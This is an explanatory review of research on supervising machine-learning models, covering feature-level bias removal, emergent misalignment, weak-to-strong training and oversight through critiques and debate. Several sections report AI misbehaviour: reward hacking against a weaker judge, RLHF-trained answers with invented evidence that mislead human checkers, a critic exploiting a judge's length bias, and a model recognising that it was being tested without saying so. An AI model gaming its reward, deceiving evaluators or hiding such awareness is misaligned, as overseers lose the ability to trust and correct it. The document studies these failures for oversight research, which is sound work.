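Ross and colleagues also found a way to postpone the human judgement until after training. They trained a network, marked the inputs it relied on most as irrelevant, trained another, and repeated the process. The second network learned a different rule from the first, and the third did no better than guessing, which suggests there were no more rules to find. An expert would then only have to choose between the first two networks.

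Biographies are harder to mark than these images. Gender appears in pronouns, first names and words such as "husband", and their positions differ between biographies, so an annotator would have to read every one. The annotator would also have to know that gender is the problem.

### Switching off features inside the classifier

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, avoided both difficulties by asking a person to judge what the model computes internally. They trained a classifier on biographies of male professors and female nurses, using the internal activity of Pythia-70M, a small language model. This activity is a long list of numbers, most of which have no clear meaning on their own. A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, learns to rewrite the list as a combination of a few "features" from a large collection, and people can often recognise what a feature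 responds to.

Their method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. A program estimates how much the classifier's error would change if each feature were zero, and keeps the features with the largest effects.
2. A person looks at the texts that activate each of these features most strongly, and at the words whose probabilities change most without it, then decides whether the feature is relevant to the task.
3. The program sets the irrelevant features to zero.
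4. Optionally, the final layer of the classifier trains again on the original biographies, with those features still switched off.

The program found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant. They removed one because it responded to female-related words in biographies of women and made words like "husband" and "née" more likely. They kept another that responded to "nurse" and "RN" (registered nurse).

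The table shows results on a set with equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column shows the classifier's lowest accuracy on any of the four groups.

| Classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Restricted to 20 keywords | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
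| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features chosen using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Ideal (trained on balanced data) | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

With retraining, SHIFT matched the ideal classifier's average accuracy and came within three points of its worst-group accuracy, without any new labels. Selecting features by human judgement also worked as well as selecting them with the balanced set's gender labels.

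The features were essential to this. Marks and colleagues also tried judging individual neurons, but could interpret almost none of them and gave up. In a separate test, people rated the features most important to this classifier at 81.5 out of 100 for interpretability, compared with 36.0 for its most important neurons. Features picked at random from the autoencoders scored 52.8, so another task could be harder to supervise this way. The raters were machine learning researchers, who may be better at interpreting features than most annotators.

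### What an hour of judging features might buy

Marks and colleagues report how many features they judged but not how long it took. At a minute each, 67 features would take a little over an hour. In that time, someone could label about 400 more biographies at ten seconds each, but if they all came from the original set, the classifier could still fit the labels equally well using either profession or gender.

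The person judged 55 of the 67 features irrelevant, so each judgement carries at most 0.68 bits, and all 67 together carry at most 45. Many of the judgements were repetitive because the model represented gender in many places and the person had to rule out each one. A biography of a male nurse would provide the missing bit in seconds, so SHIFT is worth the time only when such examples are unavailable or nobody knows to look for them.

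Quicker forms of instruction also worked surprisingly well. For the keyword classifier in the table, the researchers wrote 20 words related to the two professions, such as "hospital" and "tenure". The classifier's only inputs were each biography's similarity to each word, measured from Pythia's internal activity. Writing 20 words takes a minute or two, and the resulting classifier closed 69% of the gap in accuracy between the original and ideal classifiers, compared with 86% for SHIFT without retraining. This method requires knowing what the classifier should use, but not what shortcut the original has learned.

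Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, repeated the experiment and also tried removing features from only some parts of the model. Removing them from all the parts Marks and colleagues had used raised accuracy from 59% to 88%. Removing them only from the first layer, which represents each word without its context, raised it to 86%. Features in that layer are close to a list of words, so telling the classifier to ignore "she", "her" and common first names might have achieved most of the improvement. Internal features should have a bigger advantage over a word list when the shortcut depends on context.

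The original problem also arose partly because the model was small. When Karvonen and colleagues trained similar classifiers on the larger Gemma-2-2B, the classifiers relied mainly on profession. The one for professors and nurses was 86% accurate on profession before anyone removed a feature. To test SHIFT on this model, the researchers had to reverse the task, removing profession features so that the classifier would identify gender.

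### Removing a concept during training

SHIFT edits a classifier that has already learned the shortcut. Casademunt and colleagues (2025) proposed concept ablation fine-tuning, which removes unwanted concepts while a language model is learning a new task. If v is a direction of length one that represents the concept, and h is the model's internal activity, the method replaces h with

h − (h · v)v

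This removes all activity along v and leaves the rest unchanged. Training can't reduce the error through the concept, which is always missing, so the model has to fit the data another way.

A related method applies a penalty instead, much as Ross and colleagues did for inputs. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, worked on emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task, such as giving bad financial advice, makes it behave badly on unrelated subjects. Their penalty applies when a chosen feature moves beyond its original level in the harmful direction:

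penalty = λ Σ max(0, activation now − original activation)²

This version applies to features that rise with misalignment, and the signs are reversed for features that fall with it. With features found using financial advice, the penalty reduced misalignment by an average of 93% across six kinds of bad training data. Performance on the intended task fell by about 4%, and incoherent answers rose by 2.7 percentage points.

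Ustaomeroglu and Qu tested whether strengthening each feature made the original model misbehave and whether weakening it made the misaligned model behave better, so they did not need a person to interpret the features. This takes less human time than SHIFT and gives direct evidence of what a feature does, but it requires a way to recognise the bad behaviour. In SHIFT, a person can object to a feature before anyone has seen it cause a mistake on a test.

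With much longer training, the misalignment returned despite the penalty, apparently through other features or layers. Penalizing one internal representation of a concept therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will stop using the concept.

Removing a direction found in one model can also make another model behave worse. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reports tests on a model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction cut its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%. Removing a direction taken from a copy trained on insecure code raised the rate to 15.28%.

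How a concept is removed also matters. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) discusses an experiment in which pushing a model away from a harmful "persona" direction during training raised misalignment from about 24% to 51%, while removing the direction lowered it. Removal sets activity along the direction to zero, but pushing can make it strongly negative, which is more like telling a classifier to use gender in reverse than to ignore it. The experiment had only one training run per condition, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

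### How reliably can anyone read a feature?

Karvonen and colleagues replaced the human judge in SHIFT with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which rated how closely each feature related to gender or profession. They adjusted the instructions using 60 hand-labelled examples. Even then, agreement between Claude and the human labels, measured by kappa, was only 0.44 for gender and 0.58 for profession. Claude often missed real connections, so the researchers counted even its weakest positive rating as a match.

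It is also hard to tell which autoencoder would give a person the best features to judge. *SAEBench* (2025) includes an automated version of SHIFT that scores autoencoders by how much of the gap to an ideal classifier they close. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, found that when the test removed 500 features, scores fell as the autoencoders trained. On artificial data with known true features, the test gave worse autoencoders better scores when it removed many features. Chanin recommends against using the test. These findings don't undermine the original SHIFT result, which rests on the classifier's accuracy, but they leave researchers without a dependable way to predict where SHIFT will work.

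Newer tools describe internal activity in sentences, so people don't have to work out what a feature means from examples. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one language model to describe another's activity in words and a second to reconstruct the activity from the description. In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model recognised that it was being tested but didn't say so. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, which doesn't ensure that a description is faithful or that people will understand it correctly, so the researchers checked these findings with other methods.

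Simpler tools can be enough. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) cites work at Anthropic on models' awareness of being tested, in which adding a direction to a model's activations was more effective than complex methods. Nanda's team at Google DeepMind has moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole models and now favours work it can test on practical problems.

*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) announced a similar change by Anthropic's interpretability team on December 3. One reason is that a model's written reasoning may become a less complete record of its thinking. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Anthropic now uses tools that translate internal activity into text to monitor models in use, but the team does not yet consider these tools reliable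 enough to be a primary line of defence.

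## Supervising a model that knows more than the supervisor

In most of the experiments so far, a careful person could have given the right answer, for example by reading a film review and judging whether it was positive. Far fewer people can tell whether a model's answer about contract law is right, and those who lack the knowledge may gain little from checking it again.

Adding judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each judge is right about 80% of answers. If the judges err independently, a majority vote of five is right 94% of the time. If they all misjudge the same 20%, the vote is right only 80% of the time, however many judges there are. Real judges probably fall in between. Suppose everyone misjudges the same 10% of answers, and each judge independently misjudges one in nine of the rest. A single judge is still right 80% of the time, and a majority vote of five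 is right 89% of the time, but adding more judges can't raise that above 90%.

Kappa can't reveal mistakes that labelers share. Finding them requires a better source of answers, such as an expert with plenty of time, but not many checks. If 20% of a set of labels are wrong, 30 random checks have a 99.9% chance of turning up at least one error. At ten minutes each, the checks would take five hours.

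Shared mistakes also do more harm in training. Random mistakes follow no pattern, so they tend to cancel out over many examples. But when every judge makes the same mistake on the same kind of answer, the learner picks it up as part of the task.

### Many quick labels or a few careful ones

Mallen and Belrose (2024), in *Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation*, tested how to divide a budget between reliable and unreliable labels. They assumed that an unreliable label costs a tenth as much as a reliable one. The reliable labels were the true answers, and the unreliable ones came from a small language model with half a billion parameters. They trained Llama-3 8B first on the unreliable labels and then on the reliable ones.

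The table shows the best mix for each budget, averaged over three tests of everyday reasoning. The second column gives each budget in human time, assuming that a good label takes ten minutes and a weak one takes one minute.

| Budget, in good labels | Equivalent time | Best share of weak labels | Accuracy | Accuracy with two examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 | 3 hours | 100% | 60% | 63% |
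| 65 | 11 hours | 100% | 70% | 75% |
| 257 | 43 hours | 90% | 77% | 77% |
| 1,025 | 171 hours | 30% | 82% | 84% |
| 4,097 | 683 hours | 0% | 87% | 88% |

Mallen and Belrose describe three regimes. With a small budget, collecting only weak labels works best, because the budget yields too few good labels to train the learner. With a large budget, collecting only good labels works best. With a budget in between, a mixture works better than either kind alone.

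The shares in the table are percentages of labels, not of spending. At a budget of 257, a mix with 90% weak labels has about 1,200 weak labels and 135 good ones, so the good ones account for roughly half the spending. At 1,025, the weak labels account for about 4% of the spending.

This pattern contradicts what a count of bits would predict. In a related test on exam questions, the weak labels were right 70% of the time. By the formula for noisy labels, each carries 0.12 bits, so ten of them carry 1.2 bits and cost the same as one good label, which carries 1 bit. Weak labels should therefore be the better choice at every budget. But the formula assumes that errors are independent, and these labels all came from one small model, which probably made many errors of the same kind. Once the learner has picked up the patterns in that model's labels, including its mistakes, more of them add little.

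Some other ways to improve accuracy took very little labelling. Putting two weakly labelled examples in the prompt added five points at a budget of 65, and it hardly mattered whether the labels were right. Using the good labels for the examples the learner was least certain about raised accuracy from 77% to 79% at a budget of 257, but annotators then have to wait for the first round of training to finish before they start the second round.

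Larger models needed fewer labels. GPT-4o-mini reached 92% on the exam questions after training on ten good labels, the minimum OpenAI's training service accepted. Its earlier training may have made exam questions unusually easy for it, though. When a model already has the knowledge it needs, labels mainly show it which task to do, and a few careful ones may be enough. Nobody timed human annotators in these experiments, and a person in a hurry may make different mistakes from a small model.

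### When the learner outgrows its teacher

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) introduced the idea of training strong models on weak labels. The team fine-tuned strong pretrained models on labels that were often less than 90% accurate, and the models could end up more accurate than the labels, according to Mallen and Belrose. A strong model already tends towards correct answers because of its pretraining, so learning to answer correctly can be easier for it than learning exactly when the labels are wrong.

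This advantage can disappear if training goes on for too long. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) concludes from theory and experiments that a strong model should avoid excessive training on weak labels, because it will start to fit their errors. It also proves that, under certain assumptions,

learner's error ≤ teacher's error − disagreement between them

If the teacher's error is 0.3 and the disagreement is 0.1, the learner's error is at most 0.2. A learner that copies its teacher perfectly has zero disagreement, so the formula doesn't guarantee any improvement. The result applies to numerical predictions and measures disagreement as the distance between the two models' outputs, so disagreeing with a teacher isn't always a good sign. The teacher still has to be reasonably accurate.

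A more recent experiment shows the gain and the risk. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model by rewarding it whenever a weaker model judged its answer to a mathematics problem correct. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model replaces human judges.) The judge could solve 67% of the problems itself. The learner started slightly below that level and reached 73%, but then its accuracy fell while its rewards kept rising, because it had learned to write wrong answers that the judge accepted. Researchers call this reward hacking.

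The judge assessed every answer eight times, and the reward was the average score. Averaging reduces random variation, but it can't remove a bias shared by all eight assessments. The researchers could see when accuracy peaked only because the problems had known answers. Without those answers, the rising rewards would have looked like progress.

### Wrong answers that win approval

People can fall for persuasive mistakes too. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked people to judge answers a model gave before and after preference training, also known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The judges had three minutes to check an answer about a long story, which they could read, or ten minutes to check a computer program, which they could run and write tests for.

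Training used automatic stand-ins for human approval. For the stories, these were two reward models, one trained on human judgements of similar arguments and the other on general chatbot comparisons. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests. The table shows how often people approved wrong answers, counting only problems the model got wrong both times.

| Task | Before training | After training |
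|---|---|---|
| Story questions, specialised reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training hardly improved the accuracy of the model's answers. With the specialised reward model, the share of people's verdicts that were wrong, across all the answers, rose from 43% to 59%, which is worse than chance. People made as much effort as before, using the full three minutes on the story questions both times and spending slightly longer on the programs after training, 558 seconds instead of 540.

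Before training, the model often contradicted itself when it argued for a wrong answer, and sometimes ended up arguing for the other side. After training, its arguments were more coherent and its invented evidence was more convincing. Its programs became harder to read, and some incorrect ones passed every test the judges wrote.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later seriously challenged these findings in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*. They examined the code and found that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86% to 88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward models didn't receive the stories at all. The model therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly and could raise its reward only by making its answers more convincing.

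Chandna and colleagues reran the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and the reward hacking disappeared. It also disappeared when they kept the newer language model but brought back the shortened stories, though accuracy stayed close to chance. The original result therefore seems to depend heavily on the set-up. They didn't repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the cuts affected about a third of the problems.

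The human measurements still show that people with a few minutes can miss errors in persuasive answers, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary preference training makes models persuasive in this way. The original researchers told Chandna and colleagues that they had limited the judges' information on purpose, because real judges often lack information too. If so, the experiment is a warning about collecting approval from people who can't check the facts.

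### Critiques from a model

A model can help judges by pointing out possible flaws. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) asked people to find flaws in summaries that each covered one aspect of a longer text. Some people worked alone, and others saw eight critiques from a model, which they could use, edit or ignore.

To test whether this improved people's judgement, the researchers had writers produce misleading summaries, each with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw. The writers then checked the flaws that other people reported.

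| Result on misleading summaries | Unaided | With critiques |
|---|---|---|
| Found the planted flaw | 27% | 45% |
| Valid flaws reported per summary | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Share of reported flaws that were valid | 73% | 71% |

With the critiques, people found roughly 50% more valid flaws per minute, with little change in the time they took. False alarms also rose, from about 0.23 to 0.39 per summary, because people reported more flaws overall. Even with the critiques, people missed more than half of the planted flaws.

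*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested critiques of computer code. Experienced programmers took about 50 minutes to critique one answer. When the code contained errors that a model had made naturally, other programmers preferred critiques from a model called CriticGPT to human ones 63% of the time. People working with CriticGPT wrote more thorough critiques than people working alone. They also reported more imaginary bugs, though fewer than CriticGPT did by itself.

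The critiques also exposed mistakes in earlier labels. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training answers that a person had rated "flawless", and people reviewed the answers in which it reported a problem. They found a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially in 24% of these reviews, compared with 6% when a second person re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques. This comparison overstates the benefit of reading a critique, because CriticGPT had already picked out the suspicious answers. But if few answers have serious problems, using CriticGPT to choose which ones to review could save people a lot of time.

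To train CriticGPT, researchers had programmers plant subtle bugs in working answers and explain each bug. The programmers also checked that an earlier critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts. Someone who plants a bug knows where it is, even if it would be hard for anyone else to find. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse, probably because people disagreed more about which critique was better when they had no known bug to look for.

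Critiques didn't significantly help programmers in one test with harder problems. The programmers had 20 minutes to pick the working program from two solutions to a difficult competition problem, without running either. The researchers had sampled a model many times to find a correct solution, but gave the critic only one attempt at each critique, and it couldn't spot the bugs. More attempts might have helped.

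A model may also detect a flaw without being able to explain it. Saunders and colleagues compared how well models could tell that an answer was flawed with how well they could describe the flaw, and found no clear evidence that the gap between the two abilities shrank in larger models.

### Two debaters and verified quotes

A critique can be wrong, and a judge who couldn't assess the answer may not be able to assess the critique either. In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed having two models argue for different answers while a less capable judge picks the winner. They hoped that refuting a lie would be easier than telling a convincing one.

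*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested this by asking judges about science-fiction stories they couldn't see. Two models that could see the story debated for three rounds, each defending a different answer. They could quote the story, and a program marked each quote that matched the text. For comparison, other judges heard from a single adviser, which argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

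| Help | Human accuracy | Bits per verdict |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 0.03 |
| One adviser | 78% | 0.24 |
| Two debaters | 88% | 0.47 |

The last column comes from the formula for noisy labels. The study produced 6,476 judgements in more than a thousand hours, an average of at least about nine minutes each across all formats. If that average applies to debates, they yielded about 0.05 bits a minute.

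Reading the story would take about 11 to 18 minutes, and people who have read it get at least 89% of these questions right. The debates may therefore have saved the judges several minutes per question with little loss of accuracy. But a judge who has read the story can answer many questions about it, so debates save the most time when there are few questions or the source is very long.

Letting human judges question the debaters didn't improve accuracy. Keeping only the verdicts in which the judges had at least 75% confidence did raise it, to 94%, and left 65% of the questions. A project could accept those labels and spend its remaining time on the other questions.

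When Khan and colleagues used models as judges, the judges were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. Extra skill helped the debater defending the truth more than it helped its opponent. This advantage may depend on the verified quotes. Khan and colleagues point out that without them, the debater with the wrong answer could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to find out.

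*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the comparison to mathematics, coding and other tasks, with models instead of human judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when the adviser had to defend a randomly chosen answer. However, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that when the debaters had no extra text to quote from, debate didn't consistently beat judges who answered the question themselves.

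### An adviser that is usually right

An adviser that is wrong half the time is an easy baseline for debate to beat, because trusting it is no better than guessing. Real models are usually right, so a judge has to do better than accepting their answers.

An early experiment suggested that people can supervise a model that knows more than they do. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) had people answer difficult questions after chatting with an unreliable model. These people did better than the model alone and better than people working without it. But *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed the data and found that people who chatted for longer were less accurate on the factual questions. Many may have answered the questions they already knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest, a strategy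 that stops helping when the model knows everything the person knows.

Recchia and colleagues then chose questions that few people could answer unaided, on subjects such as medicine and evidence law. They told 192 participants that the model was usually but not always right. The participants were 55% accurate on their own and 71% accurate after talking to the model, but they would have scored 75% by copying its answers. They spent about seven minutes on each question.

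Their verdicts also gave little information about when the model was wrong. Each participant saw four questions, including one that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 answered that one correctly. Their overall accuracy implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model was right. So when a participant rejected the model's answer, the model was still right about 59% of the time. A participant's verdict reduces the uncertainty about whether the model is right by only about 0.03 bits, or 0.004 bits a minute. Even this figure overstates what the participants contributed, because in 20 of the 72 cases the model had switched to arguing for the correct answer during the chat.

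Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. They were more accurate when the model was wrong, but their overall accuracy of 73% was not significantly higher than the other group's 69%. The arguments made people less willing to trust the model in general, which helped when it was wrong but hurt when it was right. In a second study, people researched the model's answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones.

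Assistance seems to work better when people can check it against a document. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues, 2026) studied court staff who review rulings against people who never responded to a lawsuit. For each legal requirement, an assistant gave a recommendation on whether the case met it and cited the relevant documents. On requirements that took a lot of searching, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The reviewers were experts who could interpret the documents, so the assistant mainly had to find the right page.

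### Debates that judges can't check

Debate is harder to judge when there is no source to quote. Carro and colleagues had copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known subjects in science and technology, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each debater wrote three arguments of up to 100 words. The experiments involved 507 people. In each condition, the researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a false belief about the general subject.

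| Help | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| One adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Debate, then a group vote | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| Debate, then a vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% |

The three gains from debate were statistically significant, but the debate group started ten points behind the group with one adviser and finished nine ahead. With roughly a hundred people per condition, the debate group's final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than chance. There is therefore stronger evidence that debate moved people towards the truth than that it made them reliable.

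Voting appeared to help, but discussing the debate in a group did not. The votes came from regrouping people's individual answers. Individually, they were right about 61% of the time, so votes by groups of three would have been right 67% of the time if their errors were independent. The unweighted vote was right 62.5% of the time. This gap is consistent with some shared error, but there were too few groups to rule out chance.

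Models were less dependable judges. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. In the multi-judge tests, the researchers gave some models true beliefs and others false ones. Panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. Discussion raised accuracy from 58% to 64% in panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, but did not improve panels of seven copies of the same model, which fits the idea that copies share their mistakes.

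Debate may be more useful for training a model than for checking a single answer. In the mathematics experiment described earlier, Kenton and colleagues added a critic rewarded for convincing the judge that a solution was wrong. Peak accuracy rose from 72.6% to 74.7%, compared with 77.3% for training on the true answers. More importantly, accuracy did not fall after the peak, as it had without the critic, and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer.

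The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early trials, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to between 50 and 150 words stopped this, but also excluded explanations that might have helped. The researchers could choose a limit because they had noticed this bias. Human judges would have different biases, and none took part in the study.

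The size of the gap in ability between overseer and model also matters. Engels and colleagues (2025), cited in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), compared four oversight games. Debate had the highest success rate for a given gap, but success fell in every game as the model grew stronger.

### What each format asks of the judge

The table lists what a supervisor must know to use each format and what these studies measured when the model, or the person who produced the answer, knew more than the supervisor.

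| Format | What the judge has to know | Measured result |
|---|---|---|
| Label or rating | Whether the whole answer is right or good | People approved 41% to 47% of wrong story answers before preference training and 65% to 70% after it |
| Comparison or ranking | Which whole answer is better | 88% right with debate and verified quotes; no significant help from critiques on competition programs |
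| Highlight or marked passage | Which part matters, and why | People found 27% of planted flaws unaided and 45% with critiques |
| Step mark | Whether one step follows from the last | None with less knowledgeable human judges |
| Edit or counterexample | What a particular change does to the answer | Planted bugs produced better critics |
| Labelled word or rule | What a pattern usually indicates | None |
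| Principle or rubric | What a good answer should achieve | None |
| Judgement of an internal feature | Whether the model should use that information | None |

None of these studies directly compared the formats using judges who knew less than the model, so we have to infer how the formats would rank based on what each one requires.

When a model knows more than its supervisor, labels, ratings and comparisons probably become unreliable first, because one missed error can make the whole verdict wrong. A comparison is easier than a label when one answer is obviously worse. But when both answers look convincing, the supervisor needs the same knowledge for either format, and may simply choose the better-written answer.

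Checking one part of an answer takes less knowledge than producing the whole. Someone who couldn't write a proof may still be able to follow one line of it, and a critic or debater can save time by pointing to the line that matters. But a judge who checks only the parts may overlook something missing from the whole. Some flaws also involve several places, and McAleese and colleagues note that they didn't study bugs spread over many lines. When the supervision consists of marking each step right or wrong, a formal proof checker can do the marking, so no human needs to understand the steps.

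Highlights could make matters worse if people use them to explain why they approve of an answer. A judge who doesn't know why an answer is right can mark only what sounded convincing. If that was an invented statistic, the highlight trains the learner to keep that specific part of the answer.

Planting an error avoids this problem because the person who plants it knows where it is. They still need a correct example to start from and enough knowledge to break it. Planted errors also differ from natural ones. McAleese and colleagues found that their planted bugs were more severe and harder to catch than natural bugs that people had already detected. Undetected natural bugs may differ from both.

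Rules about what counts as evidence are risky when their author knows less than the model, because a misconception becomes a systematic error throughout the data. Instructions about what to ignore can be safer. For example, a supervisor can tell a hiring model to ignore gender without knowing more about engineering than the model does.

Principles, rubrics and judgements of internal features have the same advantage when they concern what people want. A patient is the best source on whether they would rather put up with pain or drowsiness, even if a model has far more medical knowledge, and they can write that preference down in a few seconds. But the preference doesn't show whether the treatment the model recommends will keep the patient awake. A person or another model still has to check that, and if a model does it, the first model may learn to exploit the checker's mistakes.
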